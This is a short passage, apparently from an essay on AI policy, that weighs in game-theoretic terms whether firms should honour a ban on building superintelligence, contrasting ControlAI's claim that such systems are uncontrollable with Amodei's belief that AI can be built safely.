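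In the game's terms, they deny that building superintelligence alone is worth 4, or even 2. If its value is negative, a firm should obey even when it expects a rival to breach, because joining in can only add to the danger. By the same reasoning, the American bill's permanent ban makes sense even without China, but its pause on advanced AI is harder to defend, because the pause would restrict a precursor to superintelligence in only one country.

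This answer works for executives who agree that superintelligence is uncontrollable. Amodei doesn't agree, since he believes it is possible to build AI safely. An executive who shares his confidence could accept everything ControlAI says about uncontrollable systems and still conclude that their own company's system would be controllable.
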